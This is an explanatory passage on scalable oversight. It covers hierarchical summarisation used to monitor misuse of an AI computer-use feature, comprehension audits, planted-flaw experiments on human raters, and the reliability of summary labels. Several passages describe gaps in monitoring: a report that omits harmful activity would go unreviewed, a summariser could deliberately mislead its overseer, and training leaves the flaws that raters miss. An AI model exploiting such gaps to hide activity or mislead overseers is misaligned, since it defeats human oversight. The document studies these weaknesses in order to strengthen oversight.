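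A model with a long context window can read a novel in one go and summarise it, but a person who wants to check the summary again has to spend 12 hours reading the book. The rater also no longer has the intermediate summaries, which might have shown where a statement came from. The rater can still check individual claims or use critiques written by a model, but the tree of summaries offered a way to produce training feedback without doing either.

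### Summaries as a tool for the overseer

An overseer can also use summaries to find out what AI systems have been doing when the full record is too long to read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic that looks for misuse of a Claude feature that operates a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises hundreds of those summaries into a report, usually about one user. The report can reveal misuse that no single summary shows. One request to click a button looks harmless, but hundreds of them may come from a click farm that is defrauding advertisers.

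Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether there was harm. The reports were harder to assess because they contain broader inferences. Reviewers read a report first and, if it suggested a violation, opened the interactions it cited along with a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues say the reports were highly reliable in practice. This procedure is good at catching reports that wrongly suggest a violation. But if a report left out the harmful activity, the reviewer would have no reason to open any interactions, although other automatic filters were also running.

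Overseers may soon need summaries of research too, as AI systems produce more of it than people can read. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that errors in this research are likely to differ from human mistakes, and that they may recur across many results because the systems share weights, data and training. Someone reading a summary of a thousand such papers is in much the same position as the rater at the top of Wu's tree. If all the papers contain the same error, the summary may present it as a well-supported finding.

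In 2026, researchers used invented languages to test how useful summaries are for this purpose. A strong model received 100 translated phrases in a language it had never seen, and had to work out the grammar and summarise it within a fixed number of tokens. A weaker model, the student, then used the summary to translate new phrases or judge whether a translation was correct. Both models had a glossary, so the student needed only the grammar from the summary. The researchers repeated this with 48 languages and measured each summary's quality by how well the student did with it, so nobody had to rate the summaries.

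A model that did the task well did not always write a useful summary. Claude Opus 4.8 translated 99% of new phrases correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93%. With the best Opus summary, the student model, Gemma-3-12B, got 43% right, about the same as the 40% it got with all 100 examples. Sonnet's best summary helped it only about as much as 15 examples. An overseer therefore can't assume that an AI that does good research will also explain it well.

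In one of the languages, the word for "not" depends on the last letter of the verb. According to Sonnet's summary, it depends on whether the subject is a living thing. Both rules sound plausible, and a student with only the summary can't tell which is right. One of the examples refutes Sonnet's version, because it uses the supposed "living" form in a sentence about pots that do not chase frogs. Gemma did best, at 50%, when it had both the examples and the Opus summary, which suggests that a summary is more useful as a guide to the evidence than as a replacement for it.

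Summaries were also more helpful for checking work than for doing it. A second student, Qwen2.5-7B, translated no better with a summary than with the glossary alone. But with a summary it could tell correct translations from incorrect ones 64% of the time, compared with 51% without one. This is encouraging for oversight, where the person usually has to check work rather than produce it. Summaries beyond a certain length made Gemma worse at translating, but not at checking translations.

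The researchers then corrupted some of the examples so that they contradicted each other about word order, much as a body of research might contain wrong results. Opus often declined to state a rule when the examples conflicted, but Sonnet still stated one even when half of them were wrong. For one language, Sonnet gave the wrong order, and its only hint of doubt was a remark that the order was flexible.

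The languages were small and artificial, with a handful of rules each, and every summariser was cooperative. The method offers no protection against a model that deliberately misleads its overseer. It also tests only the rules that the test phrases require, so a summary could omit a rare rule with little effect on its score. This is a problem for safety research, where a rare finding may be the important one.

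*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing the overseer's understanding directly. Independent auditors would pick pieces of work at an AI company and question the people responsible for them, as in an oral exam. Those people could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one of them would have to show real understanding of each important aspect. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until it had fixed the problem.

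The proposal is about AI-written code and experiments, but it bears on summaries because the auditors prepare from the original code, designs and results. If a team had learned about its own project from a summary with a serious error or omission, its answers might not match what the auditors had read. Someone still has to study the originals, as the two readers of each novel did, but only for a sample. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, it would take 90 audits. No company has tried the audits yet, so nobody knows how well auditors could tell real understanding from a good memory of the summary.

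## Measuring detection with planted flaws

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters working without AI assistance reported at least one flaw in 54% of the model-written summaries. We can't tell from that number alone how good the raters were at finding flaws, because the other 46% of the summaries may have been flawless or may have contained errors that the raters missed. Some probably did contain errors, because raters who also saw AI-written critiques reported flaws in 78%. To measure how much people miss, an experimenter has to know about some of the flaws before the raters start.

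To measure detection, researchers often plant errors in summaries instead of having experts list the natural errors in model-written ones beforehand. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural errors are fairly infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary from model to model and cost a lot to annotate. The experts may also miss some errors, which would then be left out of the count.

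### Hiding a flaw and recording it

Saunders and colleagues had a contractor write two summaries of a passage on the same topic, one honest and one misleading. The misleading summary was supposed to contain a flaw that was clearly wrong but slow to recognise. The instructions suggested contradicting a part of the passage that is hard to find or only implied, or leaving out an important detail that is easy to overlook. Contractors were told to aim for severe flaws, and they recorded each one as a critique, usually one per summary. The topics were meant to require more than a keyword search.

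A model wrote a third summary on the same topic. Each summary went to two raters who had not seen the passage before, one with AI critiques and one without. The passages were very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Raters wrote as many different critiques as they could think of, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. They also scored each summary from 1 to 7. Afterwards, the writers of the misleading summaries checked whether any critique covered the flaw they had hidden, and judged whether the other critiques were valid.

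One passage was about a girl called Yafa, and the topic was what happened to her in the winter of 1990. In the honest summary, Israeli soldiers came to take her father. The writer changed "father" to "mother" and recorded this as a critical error. The unaided rater found the flaw, writing "father, not mother", but still gave the summary 5 out of 7. A different rater gave the honest version 6. Someone who saw only the scores would hardly guess that one summary named the wrong parent.

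Another topic was the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. The honest summary listed the police service among those who prevent crime, and the writer changed this to "judges". The unaided rater reported two omissions but missed the change, and gave the flawed summary a 5, while the honest version got only a 4 from its own rater.

Writers also planted omissions. An honest summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's responsibilities ended by saying there were almost 50. The misleading version left out that sentence, so readers could mistake the few responsibilities it listed for the full set. The rater gave it 6, the same score as the honest version, and complained only about an unnecessary detail on staff numbers.

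### What unaided raters found

Without assistance, raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the true rate for summaries like these could plausibly be between about 17% and 37%. Raters wrote an average of 0.62 valid critiques per misleading summary, and the writers judged 73% of the raters' critiques to be valid.

The raters had no deadline and were told to be nearly exhaustive, so they presumably stopped because they thought they had finished. If so, they greatly overestimated how much they had covered. In an earlier version of the experiment, unaided raters spent a little over six minutes per task, about the time it takes to read 1,500 words at an ordinary pace. Many raters probably didn't read the longer passages in full, and their instructions didn't require it. They may therefore have missed some flaws because they never read the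 relevant text, and others because they read it without noticing the conflict.

The flaws also varied in difficulty. OpenAI described them as important yet subtle, but in two of the ten examples that Saunders and colleagues printed, the misleading summary was a blank answer, as if the passage contained nothing on the topic, and raters caught both. Unaided raters found the flaw in at least five of the ten, well above 27%. These examples may be easier than most, because the researchers printed only cases in which assisted raters had used at least one AI critique for every version of the summary.

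So the 27% is an average over the flaws these writers thought of, and it would change if they had been better or worse at hiding them. It is still strong evidence that careful, paid readers can miss serious errors in a text they could have read in full.

### Detection rate and precision

Two measures describe a rater's performance. The detection rate is the share of known flaws that the rater reports, and precision is the share of the rater's reports that are valid:

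$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{known flaws reported}}{\text{known flaws}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{valid reports}}{\text{all reports}}.$$

For the unaided raters, these were 27% and 73%. The two figures add up to 100% only by coincidence.

The footbridge summary shows why an experiment needs to measure both detection rate and precision. Two of its about seven claims are unfaithful: the reopening date and "a local firm". A rater who reports only the date has a precision of 100% but a detection rate of 50%. A rater who reports all seven claims has a detection rate of 100% but a precision of 2/7, or 29%. If the experiment measured only detection rate, the second rater would seem better.

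In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short highlights taken from longer descriptions. Only 24% passed both attention checks, even though passing earned them a bonus. Experts examined a sample of the marks and found that slightly over half contained no actual error. The researchers suspected that workers had marked information as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. A worker who does this would catch many planted flaws without having understood the source.

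Precision is harder to measure than detection, because a critique that doesn't match the planted flaw can still be correct. Both human-written summaries in the Azerbaijan example listed protecting ordinary citizens as a duty of the Prosecutor's Office. The rater of the honest version objected that the article doesn't list this duty. If the rater was right, the writer made a natural error and copied it into the misleading version, where the other rater missed it. If the other rater had reported it, an experimenter who counted every report of an unplanted flaw as a false alarm would have marked a correct critique as wrong.

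This is why Saunders and colleagues asked the writers to judge the other critiques. The writers knew the passages well, but each worked alone and was judging criticism of their own text. The 73% is therefore less certain than the 27%, which depends only on whether a critique matches a flaw written down in advance.

### Adding more raters

If one rater finds 27% of flaws, an obvious remedy is to combine the reports of several raters. How well this works depends on whether they miss the same flaws. The following calculation is an illustration, not an experimental result.

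Suppose that every flaw is equally hard to find, and that each rater has a 27% chance of finding it whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of $n$ raters finds it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.27)^n,$$

which is 79% for five raters. Now suppose instead that nobody ever notices half of the flaws, and that each rater has a 54% chance of finding any of the rest. One rater still finds 27% on average, but the share that $n$ raters find between them is

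$$0.5 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.54)^n\right),$$

which is only 49% for five raters.

| Raters | All flaws equally hard | Half the flaws never noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 61% | 45% |
| 5 | 79% | 49% |
| 10 | 96% | 50% |

When half of the flaws are invisible to every rater, hiring more than about three raters is almost a waste of money. Pooling the raters' reports also combines their false alarms, so precision may fall even as they find more flaws.

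Saunders and colleagues' results fit both columns equally well because only one unaided rater saw each misleading summary. A second rater would have made it possible to start telling the columns apart, since both raters would find the same flaw about 7% of the time if all flaws were equally hard to find, and about 15% of the time if half were invisible. Several raters do all miss some natural errors, so the more optimistic column is probably too optimistic.

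The researchers warned that their measures of summary quality would be especially unreliable if raters missed flaws systematically rather than at random. Earlier in the project, they had tried to test whether critiques helped people choose the better of two summaries, using the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct answer. They dropped that experiment because it needed too much labelling to show an effect. A more basic problem was that five people with the same blind spot would agree on the wrong answer.

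### Planting flaws by machine

Planting flaws by hand is expensive because a person has to read a passage before writing a misleading summary of it. In *SUMMEDITS*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) had a language model do most of this work. They wanted more reliable labels than existing collections offered. In one existing collection, AggreFact, GPT-4 reported errors in 101 summaries that earlier annotators had accepted as faithful. A new annotator found 80 of these reports at least partly correct, so at least 6% of the collection was mislabelled.

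In their procedure, an annotator first read a document and its summary, and discarded the summary if it had any error or was badly written. About 58% of the summaries passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo then produced many versions of each with small edits, some of which introduced errors. In a summary of a machine-learning paper, for example, one edit changed "novel" to "new", which kept the meaning, and another changed "limited" training data to "abundant". The same annotator then labelled each edited summary as consistent with the document, inconsistent or borderline, and the researchers removed the borderline cases, about 6% of the total.

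This produced 6,348 summaries in ten fields, from Shakespeare scenes to sales calls, for around $3,000. The researchers estimate that older methods would cost about 20 times as much per summary. Edits added and removed between three and four words on average, whether or not they introduced an error, so the size of an edit could not be used to identify errors. Annotators agreed closely after the borderline cases were removed, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92.

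Laban and colleagues put human performance at 90.9%, compared with the 27% that Saunders and colleagues found, but most of the difference comes from the task. The 90.9% is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that people accept and the share of flawed ones that they reject, so guessing would score 50%. The annotators had already read the document and approved the original summary, so they only had to decide whether a few changed words mattered. Most of the documents were under 2,000 words, and nobody had tried to hide the errors. The result therefore shows that people can recognise an error once they know where to look, but it is weak evidence that they would find the same error when reading a summary for the first time.

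*LongNovel* applies a similar idea to texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Three models received human-written summaries and instructions to introduce eight kinds of error, such as swapping a cause or inventing an event. Two annotators then checked 204 of the test summaries by comparing a flawed summary and a sound one side by side with the source. They agreed closely, but the differences between the two summaries narrow down where the error could be.

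| | Saunders and colleagues | Laban and colleagues | *LongNovel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants the flaws | People trying to hide them | A model making small edits | Three models following instructions for each kind of error |
| Typical source | 2,048 to 3,840 tokens | Under 2,000 words | 16,000 to 100,000 tokens |
| What the human checker sees | One summary of an unfamiliar passage | Many edits of a summary already checked | A flawed and a sound summary side by side |
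| Human result | 27% of planted flaws found | 90.9% balanced accuracy | Agreement of 0.902 |

In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) compared two other ways to plant errors by machine. In the direct method, a model writes a faithful summary and then inserts an error into each sentence. In the indirect method, the model rewrites the source so that it contradicts the original, and then summarises the altered source faithfully. For the footbridge, it might summarise an altered news item in which the bridge reopened in April and the council did the repairs itself. The summary would be wrong about the real news item, but its prose would show no sign of later editing. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that, without human checks, they can't guarantee that the "faithful" summaries are faithful or that the corrupted ones are wrong. Unnoticed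 mistakes of this kind would distort the detection rate, because a rater who rightly accepted a harmless change would be marked as having missed a flaw.

Nearly all of these machine-planted errors are false or unsupported statements. None of the eight kinds in *LongNovel* is an omission. In the collection built by Laban and colleagues, a summary would usually still count as consistent after an important true sentence was deleted. The hand-planted flaws included omissions, such as the missing sentence about the Isle of Man Treasury, so the older and more expensive method is still the better way to measure how well omissions are detected.

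### How closely planted flaws resemble real ones

Experimenters who plant flaws hope that raters would miss natural flaws at a similar rate. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed tests for software that detects errors in AI-written text, and warned that good performance on artificial errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones. The way an error was made can leave traces that software may learn to recognise.

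The evidence is mixed on whether planted errors are easier or harder to detect than errors models make. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had people introduce a single error into each of 889 news summaries with the smallest possible edit. They then tested how often automatic measures of faithfulness scored a faithful summary above an unfaithful one, where guessing gives 50%. The measures did so 50% to 70% of the time on the planted errors, compared with 70% to 84% on existing collections of model-written summaries. The summarising models of the time also assigned lower probabilities to the hand-edited summaries, so they would rarely have written such summaries.

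*DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a test that uses long image captions, found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 at locating planted errors but 0.10 at locating real ones, on a measure that combines detection rate and precision. The researchers attribute this gap to planted errors being local changes to otherwise clean text, while real errors are connected to how the model wrote the whole caption. Still, the models that did better on planted errors also tended to do better on real ones. A planted-error test may therefore be good enough for ranking detectors even when it greatly overstates how many real errors they will find.

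The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter. They may conflict because the models behind the older summaries made cruder mistakes than recent models do, so a careful human edit was harder to spot by comparison.

A detector trained on planted errors can find real ones, but it may also raise many false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector entirely on errors that a model had planted in scientific peer reviews, and tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector caught all 20 of the real errors that annotators had identified, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If each error was in a separate review, that means about 250 false alarms and a precision of roughly 7%.

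All three studies tested software. People may be less likely to notice the statistical traces of an edit, so planted flaws may not be so much easier for them to find, but that is a guess.

People who plant errors also tend to favour some kinds over others. When writers in part of the study by Ma and colleagues could introduce any error they liked, about 63% of the time they added something from outside the article. Only one error in 196 was a pronoun or other reference that pointed to the wrong thing. Yet Wu and colleagues found that pronouns were among the things that made a model confuse the characters in a novel. Freely chosen flaws could therefore test raters mostly on errors that people think of, and hardly at all on some that models make.

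Belikova and Rykov describe a compromise in which researchers let the model make its own errors but create conditions that make errors likely, for example by withholding information it needs. To test summaries, researchers could remove a chapter from the model's copy of a novel and then ask it to summarise the whole plot. They would know roughly where to look for invented events, and the model would have written those events in its own way. However, the test would contain too many errors of the kind that a missing chapter causes.

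For oversight, though, ordinary mistakes may not be the best standard, because training on human judgements tends to remove the flaws that raters catch and leave the ones they miss. A flaw that a person deliberately hides might resemble the remaining flaws more closely than a random slip does, but a model trained on many thousands of judgements could produce flaws in places where no human writer would think to hide them.

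### Raters who expect a flaw

Raters in a planted-flaw experiment may also behave differently from people who read summaries for other reasons. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, a third of the summaries contained a planted flaw, and the raters' only task was to find flaws. Some raters probably knew about the misleading summaries, since the contractors who wrote them were from the same workforce. Someone choosing between two summaries for RLHF has a different task, and someone reading a summary to save time may not be checking it at all. If expecting a flaw makes people more careful, ordinary readers would find fewer than 27% of flaws this well hidden.

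Information about an edit can help a model detect errors. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original summary along with the document, so it could see what had changed, its balanced accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.9%. But the original summary showed where to look as well as indicating that there might be a flaw, and a rater who only expects a flaw still has to search the whole summary.

Suspicion may also make raters report things that aren't wrong, as the crowd workers in *Real-World Summarization* did when they couldn't find the supporting text. Neither that study nor the one by Saunders and colleagues varied what raters expected, so their results can't distinguish more careful reading from a greater willingness to object. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same summaries and telling only one group that many contain errors. If the warned raters found more planted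 flaws at the same precision, they would have read more carefully. If they found more but with lower precision, they might just have become quicker to object.

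## How reliable human labels of summaries are

When experimenters plant a flaw in a summary, they know what raters should find. They have no such list of errors for ordinary model-written summaries, so researchers usually have several people judge each one and check whether the raters agree. Good agreement suggests that the raters understood the task and made an effort, but they can also agree because they all missed the same error.

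Researchers correct agreement for chance, because two raters who each accept 90% of summaries at random will agree 82% of the time without reading a word. Kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The two careless raters would have a kappa of 0, and raters who agree perfectly have a kappa of 1. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles more than two raters and numerical scores. Neither formula uses the correct labels, so high agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. If 20 of 100 sentences are false, and both raters flag the same ten of them and nothing else, kappa is 1 but the detection rate is 50%.

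Many studies of long summaries don't even report how well their raters agreed. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers and found that only 44 had people evaluate long summaries. Of those 44, 33 used several raters per summary, but only 12 reported agreement.

### Whole summaries and clauses

In 37 of the 44 papers, raters judged each summary as a whole. Krishna and colleagues tested whether smaller units give more consistent results, using 120 summaries of SQuALITY stories and biomedical papers. For the whole-summary scores, three raters gave each story summary a number from 1 to 100 for faithfulness, and each biomedical summary a number from 1 to 5. For the finer scores, the researchers split the same summaries at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced clauses. Three raters then marked each clause as faithful or not, and each rater's score for the summary was the average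 of those marks:

$$F_{\text{summ}} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} F_c, \qquad F_c \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $C$ is the set of clauses in the summary, and $F_c$ is 1 if the rater judged clause $c$ faithful. The standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale, fell in every group.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
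| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods put the summarising systems in the same order, but the clause scores gave more precise estimates for the same number of summaries. Unlike a single number, they also show where the errors are.

Some of this improvement comes from removing differences in how generously raters score. Two raters who find the same two errors in a summary might give it 60 and 85 out of 100, and marking clauses leaves less room for that. But averaging the clause marks can hide disagreement. If one rater objects to the third and eighth clauses of a 20-clause summary and another objects to the eleventh and fifteenth, both give it 90 even though they don't agree on any of the errors.

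Krishna and colleagues tested accuracy separately by planting an error in one clause of each of 50 human-written summaries and mixing these with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly, and highlighting relevant passages in the source made almost no difference. That is much higher than the 27% detection rate for planted flaws in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, but these raters were given particular clauses to judge, so they didn't have to pick out the suspect ones themselves.

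Judging every clause is slow, so the researchers also tested whether judging half would be enough. They reused the existing marks, keeping a different random half of the clauses for each rater. These scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores had, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. But the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%.

Asking each rater about only half the clauses in a summary works well for comparing systems that make many errors, but poorly for finding a rare error. If one clause is false, each rater has a 50% chance of not being asked about it, and there is a one-in-eight chance that none of the three raters is. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, but thought it mattered little because the systems of the time made so many errors. It matters more for recent models such as GPT-5, which had fabrications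 or contradictions in only about 6% of the sentences that Ding and colleagues checked.

The average also gives every clause the same weight, so naming the wrong murderer counts no more than getting the colour of a hat wrong. Krishna and colleagues suggest weighting clauses by importance, but point out that importance varies between fields and readers.

### One false sentence among many

Averages can look high even when many summaries contain an error. Suppose a summary has ten sentences, each with a 95% chance of being right regardless of the others. The expected average is 95%, but the chance that all ten are right is

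$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Two in five such summaries are unfaithful under the conjunctive rule, which allows no false sentences. A rater who labels a summary as a whole is supposed to apply that rule. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people instead accept a summary when most of it is right, a tendency they call Averaging Bias.

The researchers tested this on four benchmarks, collections of labelled texts for testing error detectors. Most had only one label per summary, so they used five small language models to judge the individual sentences. For each summary, they calculated the minimum of a model's judgements, which follows the conjunctive rule, and the mean, which gives partial credit. They measured how strongly each correlated with the benchmark's labels.

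If the raters followed the rule and the model judged every sentence correctly, the label would always equal the minimum, and that correlation would be 1. The correlation with the mean would be lower. If every summary has $M$ sentences, and each sentence is faithful with probability $p$, it is

$$\rho(\text{label}, \text{mean}) = \sqrt{\frac{M p^{M-1}}{1 + p + \dots + p^{M-1}}},$$

which is about 0.92 for four sentences that are each 90% likely to be faithful. So if the mean fits the labels at least as well as the minimum does, the raters weren't applying the rule perfectly.

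Real judges make mistakes, which distort the minimum sentence score more than the mean. If a judge wrongly objects to one sentence in a faithful four-sentence summary, the minimum falls from 1 to 0, but the mean falls only to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues proved that the minimum should still fit better than the mean if the judge's error rate is below a threshold that depends on the benchmark. To estimate the error rates, they labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand.

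For each benchmark, they also audited up to 25 summaries that it called faithful but that contained at least one sentence all five models had rejected. They checked those sentences.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fitted better | Largest judge's correlation: minimum, mean | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence rejected by each judge | Audited sentences that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
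| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39, 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19, 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40, 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39, 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The audit found real mistakes in the labels. In one summary, Barcelona were six points clear in the league, but in the article the manager was six games from winning the title. Other confirmed errors involved text left over from web pages, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. The article doesn't support that sentence, but a rater who ignored it wasn't really being careless.

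The evidence that people average is weaker than the table suggests. HaluEval provides no evidence about raters, because nobody judged its summaries. It pairs reference summaries of news articles, which were assumed to be faithful, with false versions written by ChatGPT. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers to questions and other short texts, and the annotator found 54% of its sampled sentences too unclear or fragmentary to label. The other two benchmarks had mixed results. In AggreFact-CNN, over a third of the labels came from studies in which people marked specific errors. A summary with any marked error was labelled unfaithful, so averaging had little chance to affect those labels.

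The judges may also have been too inaccurate for the test. Their estimated error rates were all below the thresholds, but the samples were small, and on AggreFact-CNN every judge's margin of error extends above the 17.5% threshold. On the other hand, a small gap between the two correlations doesn't rule out averaging. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the gap was only 0.03 when 60% of the labels came from raters who accepted any summary that was at least half right.

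Raters who miss errors produce the same pattern as raters who tolerate them. Suppose that summaries have four sentences, each 90% likely to be faithful, and that raters apply the conjunctive rule strictly but notice each false sentence only 27% of the time. Even with a perfect judge, their labels would correlate slightly more with the mean (0.49) than with the minimum (0.47), because a summary with more false sentences gives raters more chances to notice one. The test can therefore show that labels depart from the rule, but not whether raters tolerated the errors or never saw them.

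Zhang and colleagues repeated the test within sentences, using 10,270 sentences that people had labelled one at a time. A model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, which the five judges checked. For every judge on both collections, the mean claim score fitted the human labels better than the minimum. The researchers then read 20 sentences that people had accepted but in which all the judges had rejected a claim, and found that nine contained an error. One of the nine described a resolution as passing "with unanimous support", whereas the source recorded only that the ayes had it. The other 11 objections were wrong or unconfirmed, so judge errors may also partly explain why the mean fitted better. But the nine errors show that people miss some errors when they label whole sentences, which is a reason to label clauses instead, as Krishna and colleagues did.

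Human labels that wrongly mark summaries as accurate distort comparisons between error detectors. A strict detector that rejects such a summary for one false sentence is marked wrong, while a lenient detector that accepts it is marked right.

### Ninety-six summaries of short stories

The choice of raters can matter more than the unit of text they judge. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit and had three language models summarise each one. The stories averaged 767 words and the 96 summaries averaged 139, so a rater could read a story and its summary in a few minutes. The stories were too obscure for the models' training data to contain many summaries of them.

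The researchers first compared workers from Mechanical Turk with workers from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Four people from each platform judged each summary as a whole, and a summary counted as faithful if at least three of them accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers called 97% of the summaries faithful, and the Upwork workers 64%. When the researchers did the same task themselves, they accepted 45%.

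These three figures appear to describe only the 33 summaries by older models, since the researchers accepted 55% of all 96. Only eight of those 33 were faithful according to the researchers' final labels, so the Mechanical Turk workers had accepted nearly all of the 25 unfaithful ones. Anyone relying on the workers' labels would have concluded that the models had almost solved the task.

Subbiah and colleagues then labelled all 96 summaries in three ways:

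- **Annotators.** Three Upwork workers who had passed a pilot exercise judged each summary sentence by sentence and explained every objection. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- **Experts.** Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they reached a single verdict. This took about ten hours. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries.
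- **Hybrid.** GPT-4 suggested several possible errors in each summary and gave arguments for and against them. Three other Upwork workers responded to each suggestion and then judged the summary.

The annotators' kappa was 0.85, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement, but the experts rejected 19 summaries that the annotators had accepted and accepted 11 that the annotators had rejected. Most studies would have used the annotators' labels as the correct answers without having experts check them.

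To improve the reference labels, the researchers counted a summary as unfaithful if either the annotators or the experts had rejected it. They then reviewed the hybrid group's objections and kept those they judged correct. Under the new labels, 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful, compared with 35 under the annotators' labels alone.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Unfaithful summaries wrongly accepted | Faithful summaries wrongly rejected, out of 36 |
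|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Experts | 43 | 17 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 10 | 15 |

The zeros for annotators and experts don't measure their precision, because the answer key includes every error that either group reported. The key may still be missing errors. All three methods caught 20 of the unfaithful summaries, but the annotators also found two that the others missed, the experts found four and the hybrid group found six.

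The annotators, the experts and the hybrid group each caught an error that the others missed, though none of these errors is hard to understand once someone points it out. The annotators noticed that a summary had Jane forcing Margot to throw some tracking devices out of a car window, when Jane throws them herself. The experts objected to a summary that gave a terrier's real name as Tomorrow, when he only assumes that is his name after hearing a girl say "I'll see you tomorrow". The hybrid group caught a summary in which one man both rejects and insults the main character, when the insult comes from his husband.

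The hybrid group found the most errors, but it also accepted bad suggestions from GPT-4, whose instructions required it to name a possible inconsistency even when the summary had none. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father and makes the narrator the vessel of the curse. GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling the narrator a victim of the curse, and the workers agreed, even though the narrator complains of being cursed to this life.

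A model's comments can also falsely reassure people. For the 33 older summaries, Subbiah and colleagues gave Upwork workers a critique written by Claude. These workers rejected nine of the 25 unfaithful summaries, while workers without a critique had rejected 12.

The three annotators missed errors in 25 summaries and still agreed almost perfectly, so they must have missed mostly the same errors. If each had had the same independent chance of finding any error, annotators who missed this many would have disagreed often, because one would have found errors that the other two missed. Adding more annotators who worked in the same way would therefore probably have helped less than switching to a different method did.

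When raters do miss different errors, a majority vote can make things worse. If each of three raters independently has a 27% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least two of them find it is

$$3(0.27)^2(0.73) + (0.27)^3 \approx 0.18.$$

That is lower than what one rater would find alone, and far below the 61% that the three would find if a single report were enough.

The study was small, and the stories were sometimes unclear because amateurs had written them. The researchers removed the stories they couldn't agree on. They also decided which of the hybrid group's objections were valid, so the final labels depend heavily on how three people read the stories.

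### False alarms

Raters can also report errors that don't exist. The hybrid group did this when it rejected the 15 faithful summaries, but people also do it without suggestions from a model. In *Real-World Summarization*, crowd workers marked errors in short hotel advertisements, and only 24% of them passed both attention checks. The checks were easy. In one, the advertisement for a hotel in Dubai promised views across the Hudson River to New Jersey.

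Experts examined a sample of 60 marks. About half were false alarms, and only two seemed serious enough to make a customer demand compensation. After running three pilot studies and spending nearly £800, the researchers concluded that crowd workers shouldn't evaluate tasks that combine long inputs with subjective judgements.

Two workers marked each advertisement, and their marks overlapped only about a third of the time. The overlap was slightly higher for hotels with longer descriptions, where false alarms were also more common. This small difference could be chance, but it could also arise if two hurried workers both failed to find the same fact in a long description and marked it as an error.

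Published benchmarks also contain false alarms. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 statements from 14 collections, including several of news and dialogue summaries. Four language models checked every statement against its source. If a model's verdict differed from the existing label and its reasoning passed three automatic checks, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They reviewed 344 statements, at about four minutes each, and concluded that 117 of them, or 6.7% of the whole set, had the wrong label.

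Most of these corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported, so the original annotators had more often raised a false alarm than missed an error. This seems to conflict with Averaging Bias, which makes labels too generous. The results differ partly because Zhang and colleagues audited only summaries with a positive label, where they could find missed errors but not false alarms, while Seo and colleagues looked for both. Many of their items were also single statements, which give a rater no overall impression to rely on.

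The 6.7% figure could be too low or too high. The researchers didn't review labels that all four models agreed with, so they will have missed some mistakes. They may also have counted some correct labels as wrong, because they judged each case by reading a model's argument against the existing label. Such an argument can persuade people of something false, as happened with workers in the hybrid group in Subbiah's study, though the reviewers here were researchers looking for flaws in the reasoning.

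### Sentences with more than one defensible label

Seo and colleagues found another 159 statements, or 9.1%, whose correct label they considered debatable. They had already used a model to remove statements that were unclear on their own, so the difficulty usually lay in comparing the statement with its source. Some cases involved rounding, such as whether a source that gives a figure of 1,000.3 supports a statement that gives 1,000. Others required outside knowledge, such as that the Red Devils are Manchester United.

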